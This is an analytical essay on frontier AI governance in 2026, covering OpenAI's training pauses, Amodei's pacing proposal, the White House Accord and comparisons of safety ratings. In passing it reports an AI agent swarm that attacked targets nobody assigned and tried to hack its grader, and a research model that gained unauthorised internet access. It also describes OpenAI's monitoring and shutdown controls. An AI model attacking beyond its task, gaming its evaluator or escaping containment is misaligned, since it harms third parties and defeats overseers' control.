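OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had stopped any AI development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which models learn through trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*.

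The two triggers were a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a critical cybersecurity risk, while SmarterX described the evidence as preliminary. Under the Preparedness Framework, a critical rating committed OpenAI to pause until it had worked out further safeguards. Sam Altman also said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

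This is the best evidence that a voluntary safety rule can affect a company during a race. In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI stopped for only two weeks, so he may still be right about long pauses. But the framework gave OpenAI's staff a rule to cite, and the company followed it even though it had not yet settled what safeguards the rule required.

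The pause also led OpenAI to announce a lasting expansion of its monitoring so that staff would be alerted within 30 minutes of worrying behavior by a model. The monitoring would take about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted higher costs and longer waits for new models.

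Anthropic did not pause. It cited a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This reversed the companies' usual roles, but the contrast alone does not show which was more careful, because a company with better safeguards would have less reason to pause.

Anthropic had little time to take advantage in any case, because OpenAI released Astra in September. That release also raises doubts about how much the pause achieved. The UK institute later found that Astra, with its safeguards off, took over a far harder network than the one Mythos Preview had beaten. OpenAI had sold a model with more dangerous abilities than the one Anthropic had withheld five months earlier, and was relying on its new safeguards to contain them.

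A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This pause was broader than the one in August, and was prompted by a specific containment failure rather than a forecast of what a model might do. Google announced Gemini 4 on September 30 but had built it long before, so the timing does not show that Google gained from the pause.

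OpenAI seems to have announced the August pause only when it was over or nearly over. The delay protected it from competitors who might have rushed to exploit the pause, but it also meant no rival could respond by slowing down at the same time. Secrecy had also weakened the effect of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022.

### The rules of November 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework. Much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

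*Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules in November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they can get out. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem, for which the August target was 30 minutes, and the time someone takes to give the order.

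OpenAI also requires a safety case, as Google does at its critical levels. It reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. The earlier review matters because the September incident involved a research model that no customer could use, so a rule that applied only before release would have come too late.

These rules respond to failures that OpenAI had experienced, and most are more concrete than the promises they supplement. It is much easier to measure whether a job stops in 35 seconds than to agree on whether a model has become critical. The weak point is the decision to stop, because a fast shutdown system helps only if someone is willing to use it when a rival is about to release a better model.

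### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on October 9, eight days after the second pause ended, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

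The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organization that evaluates frontier models, was part of the job, and that the company had objected to how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important about safety, and a company with secret models has a legitimate reason to control what information employees share outside it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers shared more than their job required or whether OpenAI would have tolerated the same conduct from a less critical employee.

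The dismissals may harm outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which tests are misleading and what a company has left out. Employees who are unsure how much they may tell an evaluator are safest saying little. Korbak and Balesni were also well known in the field for leading the 2025 paper that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. No public evidence connects their views on that subject to the dismissals.

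In its policy, Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously and promises that nondisparagement agreements will not stop them from raising safety concerns. These protections may not cover someone in the researchers' position, because Anthropic still expects staff not to disclose confidential information.

### Speed and money

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a small group of leaders could hold back a model without asking a parent company. OpenAI's leaders stopped their most important training for eleven days in September, and Anthropic's leaders turned down the Pentagon within two days of the ultimatum. At Google, Turner's proposal for limits on military contracts went from one office to another for weeks without a decision. But Google signed its contract quickly once its leaders wanted to, so the difference may have more to do with what leaders want than with the size of the company.

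The same freedom makes promises easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes added protection. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Other changes reduced protection. The July version let Anthropic show fully unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees, when it had previously shown them to all regular staff. The main rewrite came more slowly, after Karnofsky had argued for it for a year, but the decision still belonged to Anthropic's own board.

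Fundraising gave both companies reasons to avoid a long pause. In February, the month it withdrew its promise, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. There is no direct evidence that investors asked for the change, and Karnofsky's reasons predate that round. But investors at that valuation expect rapid growth, and a promise to pause for an unknown length of time would have become a larger risk to them each year.

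OpenAI paused while moving toward a stock market listing, so a planned share sale does not rule out restraint. It may even encourage short pauses, since a serious accident just before a sale could harm the company more than losing two weeks of training. Investors are less likely to accept a pause with no end date.

Anthropic's contracts show how much harder a long pause has become. The 2023 policy included a plan to keep finances ready for one, and the 2026 version has no comparable promise. Spread evenly from its November share sale, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon would come to about $2.5 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue was about $5.6 billion a month, and it could keep selling existing models during a pause, so it could probably afford to stop training new ones for a few weeks. In a longer pause, customers would start leaving for newer models while the payments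 stayed the same. Those two contracts are also only part of what Anthropic owes for computing power.

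## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for means to slow AI down if necessary. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

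The signatories thought the world lacked the technical and legal tools to pace AI progress across the industry. They wanted the option to slow down to allow time for security measures and better oversight, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about whether AI was already moving too fast could sign the same letter. The letter did not commit their employers to anything. Two months later the chief executives took up the idea themselves, which showed more clearly what each company would accept.

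### What Amodei proposed

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wrote that this was mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a cybersecurity test, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet. He asked every frontier company to act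 as if the incident had happened to it.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access that an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

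Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but his commitment to limits on speed, the central part of the plan, depended on other companies and governments. The evaluators could still make the rest of the plan easier to achieve by reducing the problem of hidden models that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Training and technical progress would continue under the plan, and Amodei expected progress to still feel fast. He said that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He believed current models give safety researchers plenty to study.

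The strength of this argument depends on what companies would do with the time and how fast AI would advance without a slowdown. Mowshowitz noted in August that much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects humans to keep doing most AI research for years has less reason to accept the drawbacks of slowing down now.

### How far the replies bound anyone

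Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, so that delay was not a response to Amodei's essay. OpenAI's second training pause began eight days after the essay, but a containment failure prompted it, not an agreement with rivals.

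Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X and repeated his view that human-level AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He controls SpaceX and could have ordered xAI to slow down that day, but his remark included no promise to do so. He also had less to lose from a general slowdown than Altman or Amodei, since Grok had been behind its rivals and SpaceX could earn rent from Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis also agreed, but he no longer ran Google DeepMind. James Manyika, who spoke that month of a race to get the technology right, was not in charge of Gemini, and neither was DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Only Sundar Pichai and the people above him could commit Google to a slower schedule.

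*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a critical blog post, and *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) both list leaders who agreed at once, and neither list includes Pichai. Parekh's list includes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, so he seems to have answered for his company. Parekh lists Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as a dissenter. Nvidia sells the chips that most companies use to train their models, and would probably sell fewer if they trained less often.

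Mark Zuckerberg argued instead that a company can slow down without waiting for an agreement. He has a point, particularly about Meta, where he holds a majority of the votes. His view also makes it harder for other executives to call for a slowdown while blaming rivals for their own companies' speed. But he does not address the competitive pressure that the employees described in their letter. Nor did he slow Meta down, which launched its strongest models 30 days after Amodei's essay.

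### The objection about China

The White House objected that a slowdown in America would help China. President Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Parekh writes that Washington later called the idea a hoax.

Amodei partly accepts the concern. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, delaying each generation of models by 90 days would use up a six-month lead in two generations. A longer slowdown would therefore need either effective export controls or China's cooperation.

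Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with Amodei here. In his view, the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The administration was also more willing to deal with China than one would expect from its objection. During a Chinese state visit in September, it took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his next essay.

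### Whether slowing down would protect the leaders

Other critics thought the plan suited Anthropic too well. Trent called "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes the dangers worse, but did not want him to set the pace. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

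The charge is strongest if everyone slows down equally, because that preserves the companies' current ranking. An equal slowdown also saves the leaders money. They have to keep paying for new training runs while they expect rivals to release a better model every few months, and an agreement to train less often would let each earn more from its existing models. The charge is weaker against the legal rules that Amodei proposed in November, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Smaller developers could keep catching up while the leaders waited, although they would face the same rules once they got close.

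Karpf's objection does not depend on doubting Amodei's motives, because a person who stands to gain from a rule is a poor choice to write it, even if that person is sincere and the rule is good. This is an argument for letting a government set the pace, and Amodei himself had asked for government support.

### Competition law

Companies that agree with competitors to delay products also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to produce less. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

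There is some reason to be suspicious of an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI companies could delay useful safety technology in the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the companies were acting out of caution or for profit.

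Even a public offer to a competitor can lead to legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because an executive had used a call with investors to signal that the company would end a price war if its rival did too. An executive who promises to slow AI development if competitors do the same might face a similar complaint, although a safety purpose and a public debate would make the case much weaker.

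Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Companies may already discuss technical safety standards and jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. A company that slows down on its own, as Zuckerberg suggested, needs no exemption.

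### The White House Accord

The government responded on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

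TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported that Pichai attended for Google and that OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Google's parent company was thus publicly willing to accept outside audits, although Pichai had not been among those who quickly endorsed a slowdown. Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needed confidence in the technology. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the arrangement binding.

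None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord comes closest to Amodei's plan on outside evaluation, and he later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The employees had asked in July for tools to slow the industry down, but they got checks on companies that would continue at full speed. Those checks could still help a later agreement on pace, which would need someone to verify it.

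The White House announced the first deadlines two months later. On December 3 it said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards those auditors should apply are settled.

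### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

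Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the six companies that signed the White House Accord, but Microsoft was not.

This is at most weak evidence that laboratories without a parent company are readier to accept shared rules. Both documents are voluntary, and the signatories had already made most of the same commitments elsewhere. Google and Meta may also have had reasons unrelated to safety, such as their long disputes with European regulators or a wish to stay close to a White House that had not signed.

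### Anthropic slows down alone

By late November, no agreement limited how fast any lab developed AI, and Anthropic took several steps without one. Amodei announced them on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlined a federal law. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress on safety was not good enough by January.

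Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but staff may still use it for safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, noted that Amodei recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and attributed the difference from Anthropic's own period to pressure from investors and the AI race.

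Suppose a company takes 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next, and all useful work on the successor stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The 14-day wait is therefore mostly a trial of the method, and Amodei said the period might grow.

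Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from improving its models' abilities to security and safety work, and more than 100 others were following, according to Parekh. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse.

Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic may drop them without breaking a promise. Outsiders could at least start to check them, because METR had agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices. The delay may also have had commercial advantages, because postponing pretraining frees many chips to serve paying customers.

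Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay itself, but it does not support the fear that shareholders would immediately punish a company for slowing down.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. She did not report any new delay at OpenAI.

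Amodei's second essay also defends Anthropic's wish to stay ahead. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that a leader speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, Mowshowitz sees much less reason to insist on being first.

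### What the release dates show

The table compares main releases in the five months before September with those from September to early December.

| Company | April to August 2026 | September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview to selected organizations, April 7; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June 12 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra in September; GPT-6.1 Sol by November 17; GPT-6.2 Astra by early December |
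| Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro promised for June, but not released by August 5 | Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners, September 30; Gemini 4 Carbon to the public, November 10 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 8; an open-weight model in August | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, October 12; Muse Spark Open, October 15 |
| Microsoft | Seven models in June | MAI-Base-2 announced in October; seven more models, November 17 |

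Releases did not slow down. Every company in the table released new models in the autumn, and Google first offered Gemini 4 to customers 18 days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 eight weeks after its chief executive called for a slower pace, and announced its pause in general releases three weeks later.

These dates are a better test of whether companies held back finished models than of whether they slowed research. Most of the models released in October and November were probably well into training by September 12, so a slowdown in training would appear in the releases of 2027. Companies can also keep releasing models at the same rate while each one improves less on the last, although there is no sign of that here. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

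The clearest delays to training came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two laboratories without a parent company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX are not known to have postponed any training in response to the call. The difference may be due to ownership, but it may also be due to position in the race. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead for much of 2026, and in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a company with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. Google and Meta had spent the year trying to catch up, and a company that is behind gives up more by waiting.

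## What ratings and studies of the companies show

Several groups of researchers have scored many AI companies on the same questions. Their results help to check whether laboratories without a parent company behave differently, as the training delays of autumn 2026 might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI usually score near the top, but the apparent advantage of independence depends heavily on how one classifies xAI.

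### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 and sent every company a survey, which five completed. It averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

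The table shows the companies' grades alongside their ownership. The earlier grades come from the winter edition, which the institute announced on December 2, 2025, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

| Company | Country | Parent company in June 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | None | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | US | None | C+ | C (2.28) |
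| Google DeepMind | US owner, based in Britain | Alphabet | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | US | Meta | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | China | None | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | US | SpaceX, since February 2026 | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | None | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires, and the institute gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

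The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, with no difference between independent laboratories and those with a parent company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The judgment seems too harsh on Meta, which changed the wording of its promise more than the substance. It also predates OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay of its next model.

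The experts criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei has said he does not know how the military used Claude in that strike. The institute acknowledges that its experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although Google, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted broader terms from the Pentagon.

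### The scores with and without xAI

Among the five American companies in the summer edition, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.47, more than a full grade above the 1.33 average of the three with a parent company. But xAI had belonged to SpaceX for only four months, and the gap is very different if xAI is counted as independent.

| Companies compared | Average with a parent | Average without |
|---|---|---|
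| Five American companies, summer 2026 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| The same, with xAI counted as independent | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Five American companies, winter 2025, when xAI was independent | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| All nine companies, summer 2026 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| The same, with xAI and DeepSeek counted as independent | 1.40 | 1.21 |

The winter averages are approximate because they come from letter grades. Counting xAI as independent shrinks the summer gap from 1.14 points to about 0.2. DeepSeek is also hard to classify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats DeepSeek as a start-up but notes that High-Flyer owns and funds it. If both xAI and DeepSeek count as independent, the companies with a parent come out slightly ahead.

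Scores also differ greatly among companies with the same kind of ownership. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI but only 0.27 less than OpenAI, so whether a laboratory has a parent company is a poor predictor of its grade.

Ownership also directly affects a company's score on the index, because one governance indicator measures whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. This favors a public benefit corporation over a division of Alphabet. But leaving out the governance area and averaging the other five letter grades narrows the gap among the American companies only from about 1.2 points to 1.1.

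A better test would follow one company through a change of owner. xAI fell from a D to an F after SpaceX bought it, but SpaceX cannot be held responsible for the whole decline. Between the two grades, the institute added an indicator for major safety incidents, and xAI did not return the survey, which had not happened before. The image scandal, which the experts cited, began before the merger.

### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

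Even the gap in the summer edition could easily be chance. If ownership made no difference and the five American companies finished in random order, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. Adding Microsoft in a lower place would reduce the odds from one in ten to one in 15, and adding a seventh company would reduce them to one in 21. That barely passes the usual test, and only if nobody chose the grouping after seeing the grades. Among all nine companies, the independent ones came first, second, fifth and ninth. Those places add up to 17, and a random order would produce a total that low or lower about 28 percent of the time.

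More data on the same companies would not solve the problem, because ownership goes together with other differences, including country. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the other four 0.64, a difference as large as the biggest gap for ownership. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary promises, partly because they answer to binding national rules. The institute gave its experts background on those rules, but a rating built around published safety frameworks still suits American practice better.

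The founders' aims may also affect a company's grade. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies with the highest grades. But Musk had the same worry when he founded xAI, so that worry does not guarantee a good grade. A company's age could also help, because DeepMind and OpenAI have had much longer than xAI to hire safety researchers and write rules.

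Customers are another possible explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to businesses, which may ask for evidence that a product is safe before they buy it, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising. There are too few companies to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of country, age, founders and customers.

### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures what companies disclose. In the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. IBM came first with 95 points. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

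The comparison by ownership comes out differently on these scores. The three companies that were independent at the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, averaged 31.7, while Google and Meta averaged 36. Counting xAI among the companies with a parent would reverse the order, with averages of 40.5 for Anthropic and OpenAI and 28.7 for the other three.

Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison, with the same weakness, and reported averages of 46.4 for established technology companies and 35.6 for start-ups. They listed xAI as an established company because it owns X, but the established companies' published scores average 46.4 only if xAI is left out. With xAI counted as established, the averages are 41.0 and 40.4. Even that near tie depends on IBM, without which the established companies would average about 30.

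The type of customer predicts transparency better than company size does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses had an average transparency score of 68, more than twice the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made the model. But Amazon scored only 39 despite selling to businesses, so these customers do not always get the information they might want.

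A company can also raise its score by cooperating. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. After seeing their first scores, companies could correct them or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, although OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not.

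The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that exaggerates the decline because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

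A high score is not evidence of ethical restraint. IBM, which estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, has much less to hide from rivals at the frontier. The questions cover topics like water use and the sources of training data. A company could answer all of them and still release a dangerous model.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration on subjects such as outside testing and protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

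OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73 and Meta 67. The average for all 16 companies was 53, and Apple came last with 13. The two independent laboratories scored on average about nine percentage points higher than the three with parent companies, a difference of fewer than three of the 30 questions. xAI had not made the promises, so whether it is classed as independent does not affect this result.

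The study is useful partly because it includes Microsoft, which the Future of Life Institute did not grade and which declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index. Microsoft scored about as well as Google. All six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, scored higher than the other ten. The six included both independent laboratories and large technology companies, so scores differed more clearly by membership than by ownership.

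The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests in this area, while Meta and ten other companies met none. But Meta gave away the weights of its main model at the time, so it had less reason to guard them.

The scores cannot show that a company broke a promise, because a zero can mean that it did nothing or that it published nothing. They also don't show that the promises changed anything. Some companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make either. The wording was so vague that the two people scoring each answer initially disagreed almost a quarter of the time.

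An earlier check, by *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024, relied on the companies' own replies. It found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting.

### Credit for publishing

All three ratings depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute assumes official reports are true because it cannot check them, and it has too little public information to grade how well companies protect their model weights. A company can therefore raise its score by describing a safeguard well, even if the safeguard does not work.

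A written process shows that reviewers have a place in the decision to launch a product, but not whether managers listen to them. Wang and colleagues found that only Google and the start-up Inflection had shown that they empowered their trust and safety teams. They also gave Google credit for including safety assessments in its launch process. But Google had launched Bard despite its reviewers' warnings.

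The researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, though they recognized that encryption on Meta's services kept the company from detecting some abuse. A search of Meta's public documents could not have found its internal chatbot rules on children, which Reuters revealed eight months after the study's cutoff date.

A company can also fare worse in ratings for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute when its outside testing took place relative to use by its own staff. The outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Companies that did not disclose their timing avoided that criticism.

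A large company may use safeguards that it does not describe publicly. Google has protected email and cloud customers from hackers for many years, and some of that work probably protects Gemini too. Its general rules for staff complaints may also cover AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies in the index to publish a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta shared some details through the survey or had related procedures, such as an anonymous hotline. But outsiders have no reason to assume that an undisclosed safeguard is a good one. The audits that six companies accepted under the White House Accord could help if the auditors are allowed to publish their findings.

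### The companies' objections

In July 2025, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that an earlier AI Safety Index and a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI did not take all its safety efforts into account. The objection is reasonable, but Google could answer much of it by publishing more. When Reuters asked xAI about the winter edition of the index, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

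Companies that declined to join the Transparency Index gave Wan and colleagues their reasons. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it had no time to prepare a report. The second reason is weak, since the three highest scores went to companies that sell to businesses.

Companies could also object that the Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter limits on AI. One indicator in its index is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they cannot account for the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but they could affect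 a close result.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Interviews can reveal what published policies leave out, but the main studies of ethics staff at technology companies are now several years old. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues reported on work with 48 practitioners from 12 companies. They found that efforts to make AI fair often depended on a few committed individuals, who had to fit this work into schedules built around shipping products quickly.

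Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Companies often gave them little credit for it when measuring performance, so anyone who wanted a promotion had reason to spend the time on something else.

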